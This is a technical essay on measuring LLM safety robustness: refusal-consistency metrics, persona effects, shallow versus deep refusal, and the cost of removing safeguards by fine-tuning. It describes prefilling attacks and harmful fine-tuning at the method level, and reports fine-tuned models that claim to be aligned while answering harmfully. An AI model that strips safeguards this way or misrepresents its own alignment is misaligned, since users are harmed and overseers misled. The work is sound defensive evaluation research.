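Take a model, A, that gets ten harmful requests in five wordings each. It refuses six of them in every wording and the other four in four wordings out of five. That makes 46 refusals in 50 answers, a refusal rate of 0.92. Five answers form ten pairs. For the first six requests all ten pairs match, and for the other four only six do, so

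P̄ = (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.84.

Chance agreement is 0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 0.853, and

κ = (0.84 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ −0.09.

The model looks fairly consistent by raw agreement, but its kappa is slightly worse than chance because its four harmful answers fall on four different requests. Model B also gives four harmful answers, but all to the same request. It refuses that request in only one wording and the other nine requests in every wording.

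| Model | Refusal rate | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one harmful answer to each of four requests | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.853 | −0.09 |
| B: four harmful answers to one request | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.853 | 0.73 |
| Always refuses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Always complies | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined |

A model that always complies has perfect raw agreement, as does one that always refuses, so a consistency score means little without the refusal rate. Kappa doesn't solve this problem because its formula divides zero by zero for both models.

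Kappa works better when the answers are more evenly divided. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) gave two Llama 3 models five paraphrases of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must spare one of two groups. Pairs of answers agreed 81% of the time, slightly less than for model A, yet the average kappa was 0.56. These figures imply that about 57% of pairs would agree by chance, which leaves far more room for agreement above chance than in a test where 92% of answers are refusals.

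Kappa and raw agreement can rank two models differently only if their refusal rates differ, because models with the same refusal rate have the same chance agreement. Kappa also becomes erratic when refusal rates are near 100%. At a refusal rate of 98% with five wordings, raw agreement must be between 0.96 and 1, and a few answers can change kappa a lot.

The comparison of A and B also raises a problem for the claim that consistency predicts how hard a model is to attack. The two models give harmful answers equally often, and their agreement scores differ only because B's harmful answers are concentrated on one request. It isn't obvious that this would make B harder to attack. If a tester selects models with equal refusal rates over all 50 prompts, agreement scores measure only this concentration.

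It is better to match models on their refusal rate for plain requests and then measure what changes under the other conditions. Suppose models A and B both refuse all ten requests in the plain wording, and each then gives four harmful answers to the 40 reworded prompts. Refusal falls by ten percentage points in both, but the harmful answers involve four requests for A and one for B. Reporting both the drop in refusal and the number of requests affected shows how much safety a model loses and how widely the loss spreads.

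Larsen scores each request by the share of answers with the most common label. This score is easy to read, but it adds little when there are only two labels. If a model refuses each request in most of its answers, as A does, its average score equals its refusal rate. With Larsen's three labels, Gemma 3 12B was the most consistent of the four models, at 0.965, although it had the lowest refusal rate, at 78.5%. Qwen3 8B had the highest refusal rate, 92.5%, and tied for the lowest consistency, 0.938. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, models that gave more harmful answers to the original requests also tended to change their decisions more often, so neither refusal rate nor consistency can be used as a substitute for the other.

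Park and colleagues score the effect of personas with

1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the ASR across personas),

where the ASR runs from 0 to 1 and the condition without a persona counts as one of six. For Llama-2-7B under the attack described above, the six rates are 2%, 14%, 58%, 16%, 10% and 44%. Their standard deviation is 0.20, so the score is 0.60. Vicuna-7B scores 0.977, the best of the seven models, because the attack succeeds at least 94% of the time whatever the persona.

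This score also ignores the direction of a change. Llama-3.1-8B scores only 0.621, even though every persona made it safer, lowering its ASR from 90% without a persona to as low as 38%. To predict how easily a model becomes harmful, a tester should count changes toward harm separately from changes toward safety.

At temperatures above 0, scores for paraphrases or personas also need correcting for random sampling. If a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.9, two answers to the same text match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An agreement of 0.82 between paraphrases would then show no effect of wording. To correct for this, evaluators can send each wording several times and compare agreement between different wordings with agreement among repeats of the same wording. Otherwise, sampling noise looks like inconsistency and weakens any correlation between the scores and robustness to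 harmful fine-tuning.

### Two scores for personas

When the answers are ratings, spread is a more natural measure than the share of exact matches, because a change from 4 to 5 should count for less than one from 0 to 5. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, introduced a pair of scores that separate random variation from the effect of personas. The model answers each question q several times in each persona p. Let μₚq be the mean of those repeated answers and σₚq their standard deviation. Robustness is the inverse of the average spread within a persona:

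R = 1 / (average of σₚq over all personas and questions).

This R is unrelated to the refusal rate R(m). Susceptibility is the spread between the personas' mean answers, averaged over questions:

S = average over q of (standard deviation of μₚq across personas).

In a small example, two personas each give four answers to one question. The first answers 4, 4, 4, 4, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0. The second answers 1, 1, 3, 3, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The average standard deviation within a persona is 0.5, so R = 2. The means of 4 and 2 have a standard deviation of 1, so S = 1.

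A high R means that the model gives similar answers each time it is asked the same questions in a given role. The meaning of S depends on the questions. On a moral questionnaire, the model should answer as the persona would, and a priest and a gang member should answer differently, so a high S can be a sign of good role-play. On harmful requests, we want the model to behave safely in every role. If a tester puts harmfulness scores into the same formulas, a low S means that changing the persona has little effect on how harmful the responses are.

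Both scores can mislead at the extremes. R has no upper limit and grows very large when repeated answers are almost identical, so it can exaggerate small differences between very steady models. S shrinks when nearly all answers have the same value, whatever that value is. A model that always complied fully would therefore have an S of 0 on harmfulness scores, the same problem as with perfect agreement.

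### What fine-tuning does to the persona scores

Costa and Vicente used these scores to study persona-model collapse in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. Every version of each model answered the moral questionnaire at a temperature of 0.1.

Repeatability (R) fell by an average of 75% after insecure-code training and 60% after secure-code training. These percentages understate the contrast because R is the inverse of the spread of repeated answers. A fall of 75% means that the spread became four times as large, and a fall of 60% means that it became two and a half times as large. R fell more after insecure-code training in every model family, by 66% to 88%.

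Repeated answers also varied more widely after insecure-code training than after secure-code training. When answers varied at all, they stayed within one point of each other on the six-point scale about two-thirds of the time after secure-code training, but spanned at least two points 49% to 74% of the time after insecure-code training. In GPT-4o, a single persona's answers to a single question spanned four or more points in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure-code training, compared with two cases after secure-code training and none in the original model.

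S rose by 70% on average after insecure-code training, with increases of 37% to 112% in the individual families. In all four families, ratings moved toward the two ends of the scale, which pushes the personas' averages apart even if each persona becomes cruder. The rise in S therefore isn't evidence that the models became better at playing different characters. Costa and Vicente measured the overall shift in ratings with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. It averaged 2.03 bits between the original and insecure versions and 0.57 bits between the original and secure ones.

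The effect also appeared on a personality questionnaire, where GPT-4o's R fell by 77% after insecure-code training and 57% after secure-code training, while S rose by 88% and 1%. It appeared again when Costa and Vicente trained two Qwen models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice instead of code, with gentler settings than before. R fell by 38% to 47%, compared with 26% after training on good medical advice. S rose by only 4% to 16%, and several of these rises were within the margin of error.

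A general loss of ability is not a good explanation for the lost consistency. None of the four model families lost a statistically detectable amount of accuracy on MMLU after insecure-code training. When GPT-4o had to look up numbers in a table and reply in the questionnaire's format, all three versions got 300 out of 300 right. But fine-tuning did other damage in some cases. Qwen3's coherence on open questions fell from 98.8 to 45.6 out of 100 after training on secure code, lower than after insecure code. It is therefore hard to tell how much of that model's lost consistency has to do with personas.

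Costa and Vicente left a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, out of the main analysis because both kinds of training made it answer most open questions with code. Its scores show that S alone can hide a large change in a model's ratings. After insecure-code training, 75% of its ratings were 5, up from 32%, yet S only rose from 0.79 to 0.88.

They also looked for the collapse inside Qwen3, by recording its activations for 1,000 persona prompts and estimating in how many independent directions they varied. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, the estimate is

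(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

This measure equals the number of directions if all have the same variance, and it approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. In the final layer, it was 10.5% lower in the insecure version than in the original, a drop about seven percentage points larger than in the secure version. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two trained versions differed by only half a percentage point. Each version was trained only once, so this result is suggestive at best.

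Because all of these changes followed fine-tuning, what the study offers for testing the claim is a well-specified way to measure both scores.

### Why asking the model is not enough

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* shows why a test that takes even less work can fail. The test is to ask a model what kind of assistant it is and check whether the answer stays the same. The paper fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, then asked each resulting model 150 times whether a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one fit it better. It also had the models answer 350 questions ten times each and counted the questions for which the worst of the ten answers was harmful.

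Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. This matched their behavior, since their worst answer was harmful for 87% to 93% of questions. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description in every trial, although their worst answers were harmful for 65%, 97% and 92% of questions, respectively. The paper calls the first group coherent personas and the second group inverted personas. Initial tests on Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar division.

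The inverted models also failed to recognize their own harmful answers. When asked whether it was more likely to give one of its own answers or an alternative, the insecure-code model chose its own 97% of the time if that answer was fairly harmless, but 14% of the time if it was very harmful. Results in other formats were less one-sided. On a self-assessment scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the inverted models averaged between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 before fine-tuning.

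The inverted models would get a perfect agreement score on the choice between descriptions, even though their behavior contradicts the answer they give. A consistency test should therefore score how a model responds to harmful requests. It should also sample more than one answer, because every model in the study looked less harmful in a single run than in the worst of ten.

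## Measure how deep refusal goes in the output

A model can refuse harmful requests consistently across wordings and personas even if its refusals depend on the first few tokens of its answer. A consistency score can't detect this dependence, so a tester also needs to measure how far into an answer the effect of safety training reaches.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the problem its usual name, shallow safety alignment. When they sent 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. When they made the pretrained version of Llama, which has had no safety training, start each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For pretrained Gemma,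 it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

A pretrained model already continues a refusal once one has begun, so safety training can get most of its effect just by making the opening of a refusal more likely. Little in ordinary safety training teaches the model to refuse partway through an answer. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to explain a crime and then stop. Training on feedback uses the model's own answers, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful openings left to penalize.

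### Comparing a model with its base, token by token

To measure depth, a tester takes a harmful instruction x with a harmful answer y and gives both the safety-trained model and its base model the first k − 1 tokens of that answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions for the next token is

D(k) = Σᵥ p_safe(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) · ln [p_safe(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁)],

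where v runs over all possible tokens. The tester averages D(k) over many answers and plots it against k. A high value at k = 50 means that safety training still affects what the model writes after 49 tokens of a harmful answer.

In the invented example below, the next token either turns toward a refusal or continues the harmful answer. The base model turns toward a refusal with probability 0.10 at the first token and 0.05 at later tokens.

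| Position in the harmful answer | Shallow model: probability of turning to refusal | Shallow model: D(k) | Deep model: probability of turning to refusal | Deep model: D(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 2.16 | 0.98 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.91 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.70 | 1.50 |

Both models begin their response with a refusal 98% of the time. If that rate holds for every wording and persona, their consistency scores are also the same. They differ only after a harmful answer has begun. The real Llama and Gemma models that Qi, Panda and colleagues measured resemble the shallow model, because their divergence is much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

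KL divergence has no direction, so a change of tone counts as much as a change toward safety. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used a measure that avoids this problem. For each token yₜ of an unsafe answer, they computed

δ(t) = ln p_unaligned(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − ln p_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

which is positive only if safety training made that token less probable. At position 50 in the example, δ is about 0.01 for the shallow model and 1.15 for the deep one. Kumar and colleagues compared their trained models with versions of the same models whose safeguards had been stripped out, which is an option when a developer hasn't published the base model.

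Another useful control is to repeat the measurement on harmless requests. If the divergence is high on those too, the training might just have changed how the model writes. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained with its method showed high divergence throughout answers to harmful requests but very low divergence on general ones.

Models that reason before answering also make it harder to say where an answer's "first tokens" are. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before committing to a decision. Its divergence from the untrained model is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision and then fades. Counting from the start of the output would make this model look deep, although its safety may still hang on one decision. For such models, testers should count positions from the decision as well. (These two results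 describe models before any further fine-tuning.)

A behavioral test needs no base model. The tester supplies the opening of a harmful answer and counts how often the model returns to refusing. As Qi, Panda and colleagues supplied more tokens to the Llama and Gemma models, the ASR rose from near zero to over 50%. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that 25 tokens cut the refusal rates of several newer models from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but was below 25% after 100 tokens.

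### Why fine-tuning changes the first tokens most

Fine-tuning on a harmful answer minimizes −ln p for each of its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The model computes probabilities from raw scores, and training pushes up the target token's score in proportion to 1 − p. In the example, the shallow model gives the harmful answer's first token a probability of 0.02, so 1 − p is 0.98. It already gives the fiftieth token 0.94, so 1 − p is only 0.06. The push is therefore much larger at the start of the answer, although how far the weights move also depends on how strongly each score responds to them.

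Qi, Panda and colleagues confirmed this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The loss and gradients were much larger at the first few token positions, where the model's predictions also changed most. The attack success rate reached 87.9% within six weight updates.

By the same arithmetic, depth will probably give only partial protection. The deep model in the example gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.30 at the fiftieth token, so the push there is 0.70. Fine-tuning has to change this model at more positions, but it also gets a strong signal at each one. If one weight change makes the model continue the harmful answer at all of these positions, the extra depth may disappear quickly.

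Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a related explanation of why safety training is shallow. By autoregressive consistency they mean a model's tendency to continue in the direction its text has already taken, which is different from behavioral consistency across prompts. They prove that if, after some position, the base model gives every next token of the training answers a probability above 1 − ε, then the gradient of its predictions there is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the raw scores depend on the weights. Training on the later tokens of a refusal therefore changes the model very little.

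The bound is useful only when ε is small. It is 0.14C at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 0.5 it reaches C and no longer restricts anything. The probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured in two Llama models levelled off around 0.5. So the theorem describes a mechanism that probably contributes to shallow alignment, but it doesn't establish how much.

Harmless data can also produce large gradients at the opening of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues point out that chat models give very high probability to friendly openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in task datasets usually start directly with the content. Training on those answers therefore produces large gradients at the same positions where refusals begin. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize dialogues from the Samsum dataset, the ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in ten updates, and then only to 25.5% after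 more than 600. They hypothesize that the large gradients at the opening explain this rise. In support, they found that raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates reduced the ASR after this training from 23.4% to 3.8%.

### The 2024 experiment that deepened refusal

To test whether deeper refusal helps, Qi, Panda and colleagues wrote 256 recovery examples, each with a harmful instruction, the beginning of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. In half of the training samples they left out the harmful beginning, and in the rest it was up to 100 tokens long. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples, mixed with harmless instructions and the model's own earlier answers to them. None of the harmful instructions appeared in the safety tests. The model stayed about as useful after training, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

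Divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as intended. The success rate of attacks that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. For attacks that supplied 40 tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%.

The protection against fine-tuning was much less even. The table shows the ASR on plain harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning of each version.

| Data used for later fine-tuning | Original model | Deepened model |
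|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| "Absolutely obedient agent" identity | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase (tested with the trigger) | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| Math problems | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Deepening refusal prevented most of the accidental damage from harmless data, but the deepened model still answered more than half of the harmful requests after an attack with 100 harmful examples. Some of the differences depended on the training settings. With the gradual learning rate, the ASR after identity training was 44.8% for the original model and 37.0% for the deepened one. After the trigger attack, the deepened model did slightly worse than the original, with an ASR of 83.6% compared with 80.5%.

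These figures come from a fixed amount of training, so they don't measure how much training an attack needs. The deepened model, at an ASR of 55.2%, might have reached 88.9% after a few more updates, or it might never have reached it. The comparison also can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of extra safety training, because it includes no model trained on 256 ordinary refusals.

Lyu and colleagues included such a control, but only for attacks through text. They further trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on either ordinary refusals or recovery examples. When they supplied the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack succeeded 75.3% of the time on the model trained on ordinary refusals and 3.8% on the one trained on recovery examples. So the gain against supplied openings comes from depth. Nobody seems to have run this control for harmful fine-tuning.

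### Constraining the fine-tuning

Qi, Panda and colleagues also tried to protect the opening tokens during fine-tuning. Their constrained loss multiplies the gradient for the token at position t by

wₜ = 2σ(βₜ[ln p_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − ln p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), p_aligned is the model before fine-tuning and p_θ is the model as it trains. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the training token becomes more probable than it was originally. They set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Once a token has become e (about 2.7) times as probable as before, its weight is 0.24 if β is 2, but still 0.95 if β is 0.1. The first few tokens therefore soon stop changing, while the rest of the answer keeps learning almost normally.

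With this loss, the attack with 100 harmful examples raised the ASR to only 4.6% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.9% for Gemma, compared with 88.9% and 81.6% under ordinary fine-tuning. This is better evidence than the divergence plots that the first tokens are important, because the constraint acts on those tokens specifically. Using the weak setting (0.1) on every token gave an ASR of 86.2%. Using the strong one (2) on every token gave 0.5%, but the model then learned harmless tasks less well. Performance fell slightly on database queries and more on dialogue summaries, and accuracy after training on math problems was only 2.1% instead of 41.7%. The constraint also relied on the gradual learning rate, without which the ASR after the harmful examples was 29.1%.

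The constrained loss only works if the defender runs the fine-tuning, as when a company sells fine-tuning as a service. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss instead. A low attack success rate under the constrained loss therefore shows that the training service is protected, and it shouldn't count as evidence that the model itself is hard to attack.

The same limit applies to newer methods of this kind. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also constrains safety-related tokens during fine-tuning. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) reports average attack success rates of 2.0% and 16.6% after direct fine-tuning on two harmful datasets. These rates are over 90% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, and also lower than with the 2024 constrained loss.

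### Deeper alignment since 2024

Later work has made models much more resistant to attacks that supply the opening of an answer, but most of it tests only prompts and supplied text. Kumar and colleagues trained three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, ordered from easy to hard. Averaged over the models, δ at positions 20 to 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 after standard training on the same data. A typical token of an unsafe answer was therefore about 8,100 times less likely than in the unaligned model, versus 27 times less likely after standard training.

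Total suppression about tripled in all three models, but the behavioral gain was smaller and varied between them. The success rate of attacks that supplied an opening fell from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 41.6% to 29.1% on LLaMA-3-8B. A given increase in δ therefore doesn't translate into a fixed amount of protection. Suppression rose at nearly every position, which may reflect stronger training overall as much as a shift toward later tokens, so testers should report both suppression at late positions and its ratio to suppression at the start. Kumar and colleagues didn't fine-tune the finished models to see whether the gain lasted.

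How deep refusal goes can also depend on the kind of attack. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. With a 100-token passage, this attack succeeded 34.3% of the time on the model trained on recovery examples, but only 5.9% of the time on a model trained on refusals that resume after such interruptions. When the harmful text came at the start, the attack succeeded about 21% of the time on both models, so a single depth score based on openings would have rated them the same. These tests also changed only the text, not the model's weights.

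Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested later fine-tuning and found that deep refusal can disappear quickly. Their version of Gemma-2-9B, trained on recovery examples, refused about 90% of the time when given the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer. After 50 updates on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset, it refused about 10% of the time. The deepened Llama model from 2024 kept nearly all its safety after training on harmless data, but it was tested on plain requests, without a harmful opening. The results may differ because harmless fine-tuning removes the deep part of a refusal first and leaves the first few words intact. The model would then still pass an ordinary safety test despite having lost its extra protection. The two experiments also used different models and data, so checking this explanation requires testing one model both on plain requests and with harmful openings.

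*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses even on plain requests. It compared the standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version trained on 256 safety augmentation examples and another trained on about 10,000 refusals. The standard model started with an ASR of 6.2%, and the other two started at 0%. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, the ASR was 75.4% for the standard model, 85.7% for the 256-example version and 59.6% for the 10,000-refusal version. The 256-example version also ended up worse than the standard one when the experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, and for both models when the harmless data came from Dolly instead.

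If those 256 examples resemble the recovery examples of 2024, as their number and description suggest, this result fails to replicate the protection against harmless data. The fine-tuning was harsher, though, with a learning rate 2.5 times as high. It also lowered the standard Llama model's MMLU score by almost 14 points, so some of these models might no longer count as capable. With LoRA, the same 100 examples raised the ASR of the version with 256 examples to 24.5%, while the standard model stayed at 2.4%. The version with 256 examples started with a lower ASR, but this didn't make it more durable in any of these comparisons on Llama.

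### What fine-tuning leaves inside the model

Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harm intact but breaks the step that turns recognition into refusal, which they call safety routing. When they decoded the fine-tuned Llama model's activations layer by layer, the signal for refusal words still rose toward the output, but the signal for compliance rose higher. Making each answer start with a short apology cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version trained on 10,000 refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version trained on 256 examples. Ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0%.

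They also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Replacing the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal, which they take as evidence that this layer controls whether the model refuses. This result is nearly guaranteed, since the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next token. The recovery from a short opening is more convincing, because a fixed apology contains no information about which requests are harmful.

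Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found a similar hidden signal after harmful fine-tuning. In chat models, a marker shows where the assistant's turn begins. Inserting this marker again partway through a harmful answer often made models go back to refusing. A simple classifier using the activations at the inserted marker distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. When used as a defense, it still caught about 90% of harmful answers from Gemma-2 after harmful fine-tuning, and nearly all of them from Llama-2. This defense requires control over the software that runs the model, so it doesn't make published weights harder to attack.

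In *From Shallow to Deep*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) used a different probe, a classifier trained on Llama-2-7b-chat's activations at the end of a request. It identified harmful requests with over 98% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to near chance once the answer had a compliant opening. They conclude, less hopefully, that the model loses the information that the request is harmful. The results from the inserted marker suggest instead that the information survives in a form that the classifier, trained at a different position, couldn't detect.

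Zhou, Song and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train models to stop after a harmful beginning, with a penalty that grew with every harmful token. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, their Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of only 1.8%, the strongest published result on depth and harmful fine-tuning. There are two reasons to discount it. The safety training used requests from HEx-PHI, the benchmark behind the 2024 figures, so the model may have been trained on the same requests used to test it. The comparison figures, including 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, also match those of 2024 down to the standard deviations, which suggests that the researchers copied them instead of running the attacks side by side. Attacking both versions in the same way and testing them on new requests would show whether the gain is real.

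Refusal depth can be restored after fine-tuning, but so far only partly. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) did this in models that had lost safety through training on ordinary tasks, though attacks that supplied the start of the response still succeeded 44.5% of the time.

### What depth adds to a consistency score

Consistency tests vary the request, while depth tests vary the beginning of the answer. Depth tests are therefore most useful when models' consistency scores are too similar to tell them apart. For example, ten models might all refuse at least 98% of harmful requests under every wording and persona, yet differ widely in how often they refuse after 5, 25 or 100 tokens of the answer have been supplied.

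Measuring depth also helps to interpret a correlation between consistency and robustness. If more consistent models need more harmful examples to break, the reason might be that their refusals also go deeper into the output. If the correlation disappears among models with equally deep refusals, consistency was only a proxy for depth, and a tester could supply the openings of responses instead of using personas and paraphrases. If the correlation remains, that would support the stable-character account, or at least rule out depth as the whole explanation.

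There is only weak evidence that depth itself predicts how much fine-tuning a successful attack needs. The best comparison uses one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 and measures ASR after a fixed attack, and the results with harmless data disagree. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings, and that finding a localized refusal mechanism doesn't show that safety as a whole is an added filter. A correlation study should therefore test depth as a second predictor alongside consistency.

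For each model, the tester should record the refusal rate after supplying response openings of several lengths and, where a base model exists, the average δ at late positions. The test should also include harmless requests, because Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that the deepened Llama-2 refused more of them. Repeating the depth test after about 50 updates on harmless data would also help, and it takes no harmful training data. A model whose refusals stay deep after those updates is a better candidate for withstanding a lot of harmful fine-tuning than one whose refusals were deep only on release.

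## Measure what it costs to remove safety behavior

Testing consistency and refusal depth as predictors of robustness requires an outcome that differs between models. Harmfulness after a strong attack is a poor choice because most models look nearly the same by that measure.

### Why harm after a strong attack is a poor outcome

Hossain and colleagues tested nine attacks on the 21 open models in TamperBench. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, they tried 40 training configurations. They kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. Under its worst attack, every model scored above 0.74 on the scale from 0 to 1. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across the malicious attacks. Size didn't protect Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 0.93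 after harmful fine-tuning.

This is bad news for anyone releasing weights, and it also leaves a predictor almost nothing to predict. Suppose that the models' true scores after an attack have a standard deviation of 0.01, and that chance in training and grading adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. Even a predictor that matched the true scores perfectly would have a correlation with the measured scores of only

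0.01 / √(0.01² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.32.

A tester could easily conclude that consistency is a weak predictor when the real problem is the outcome.

The remaining differences can also make one model look more resistant than another when both refuse about equally often. After the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base refused 12% of the time and Qwen3-8B-Base refused 10% of the time, but their average scores were 0.76 and 0.84. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

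Larger differences reappear when the attack is weaker. Hossain and colleagues also ran an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, after which Qwen3-8B scored 0.56 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.39. In the main benchmark, the same models had scored 0.81 and 0.83 after harmful LoRA fine-tuning, so the gap was much smaller and in the opposite direction. Booster, a defense that trains a model to learn less from harmful examples, reduced Qwen3-8B's score under the weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model in this experiment still scored at least 0.82.

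These results cover only a few models, but they suggest that which model looks more robust can depend on the size of the attack. A tester can't know the most informative size in advance, so it is better to measure harm at many points during training and find where each model crosses a threshold.

### Define the cost and read it from a curve

Safes already have ratings of this kind. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) gives the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't imply that nobody could open the safe with other tools or more time.

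For a language model, let ASR(b) be the attack success rate after an attack with budget b, and let U(b) be the model's score on a capability test. With a threshold τ and a permitted capability loss δ, the attack cost K is the smallest b for which

ASR(b) ≥ τ and U(b) ≥ (1 − δ) · U(0).

If τ is 50% and δ is 10%, K is the smallest budget that makes the model answer half of the harmful requests while keeping at least 90% of its original capability score.

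The attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 harmful examples shows how this works, because Qi, Panda and colleagues tested the model every two steps.

| Training steps | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 1.5% | 22.4% | 76.4% | 87.9% |

The model crosses 50% between steps 2 and 4. Assuming that it stays capable and that the ASR rises in a straight line between those points,

K = 2 + 2 × (50 − 22.4) / (76.4 − 22.4) ≈ 3.0 steps.

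Interpolating on the log-odds scale also gives 3.0, so using a straight line doesn't change the estimate here. But we only know that the crossing came after step 2 and no later than step 4. If crossings can come anywhere from a few steps to thousands of steps into fine-tuning, testing after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on locates each one to within a factor of two.

The choice of threshold affects how precise the estimate is. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested the model on 330 requests, so an ASR of 50% has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. The curve rises by 27 points per step at that level, so this error shifts the crossing by only about 0.1 steps. At a threshold of 80%, the crossing comes at about step 4.6, where the curve is much flatter, so sampling error alone shifts it by almost 0.4 steps.

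A threshold can also be too low or too high to compare models. Mistral-7B-Instruct had a StrongREJECT score of 0.64 before any tampering, so its cost at a threshold of 0.5 would be zero. At a very high threshold, many models may level off before they reach it. A threshold near the middle avoids most of these problems, but two models' curves can still cross if one loses its safety behavior sooner and the other eventually loses more of it. The tester should therefore choose the main threshold before running the attacks and also report the costs at a lower and a higher one.

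The unit of the budget also matters, because a step can process one example or a hundred, and examples vary in length. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on two harmless datasets with the same number of examples, one run cost $37.95 and the other $17.42, because the first dataset contained more text. Measuring compute would account for this difference, but compute also grows with model size, so large models would look robust just because they take more compute to train. The number of examples processed, counting repeats, is probably the best main unit for comparing models of different sizes, provided every model gets the same data. Steps are still worth reporting, as is compute, which is closer to what an attacker pays.

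### Models that never cross

Some models may not reach the threshold even with the largest number of fine-tuning examples the tester can use. If that number is 1,000, the result for such a model is "more than 1,000", which statisticians call a right-censored value. Dropping the model would exclude the kind of case that the claim about consistency is meant to predict. Recording its result as 1,000 would treat it like a model that reached the threshold on the last example.

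Suppose five language models have costs of 40, 90, 200, more than 1,000 and more than 1,000. Their average cost is unknown, but the median is 200. A rank correlation can treat the last two as tied for highest if all five had the same maximum budget. Survival models, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can also handle unequal maximum budgets. If a language model crosses the threshold, the survival model uses the probability of crossing at the observed cost. If it doesn't cross, the survival model uses the probability that the cost exceeds the budget.

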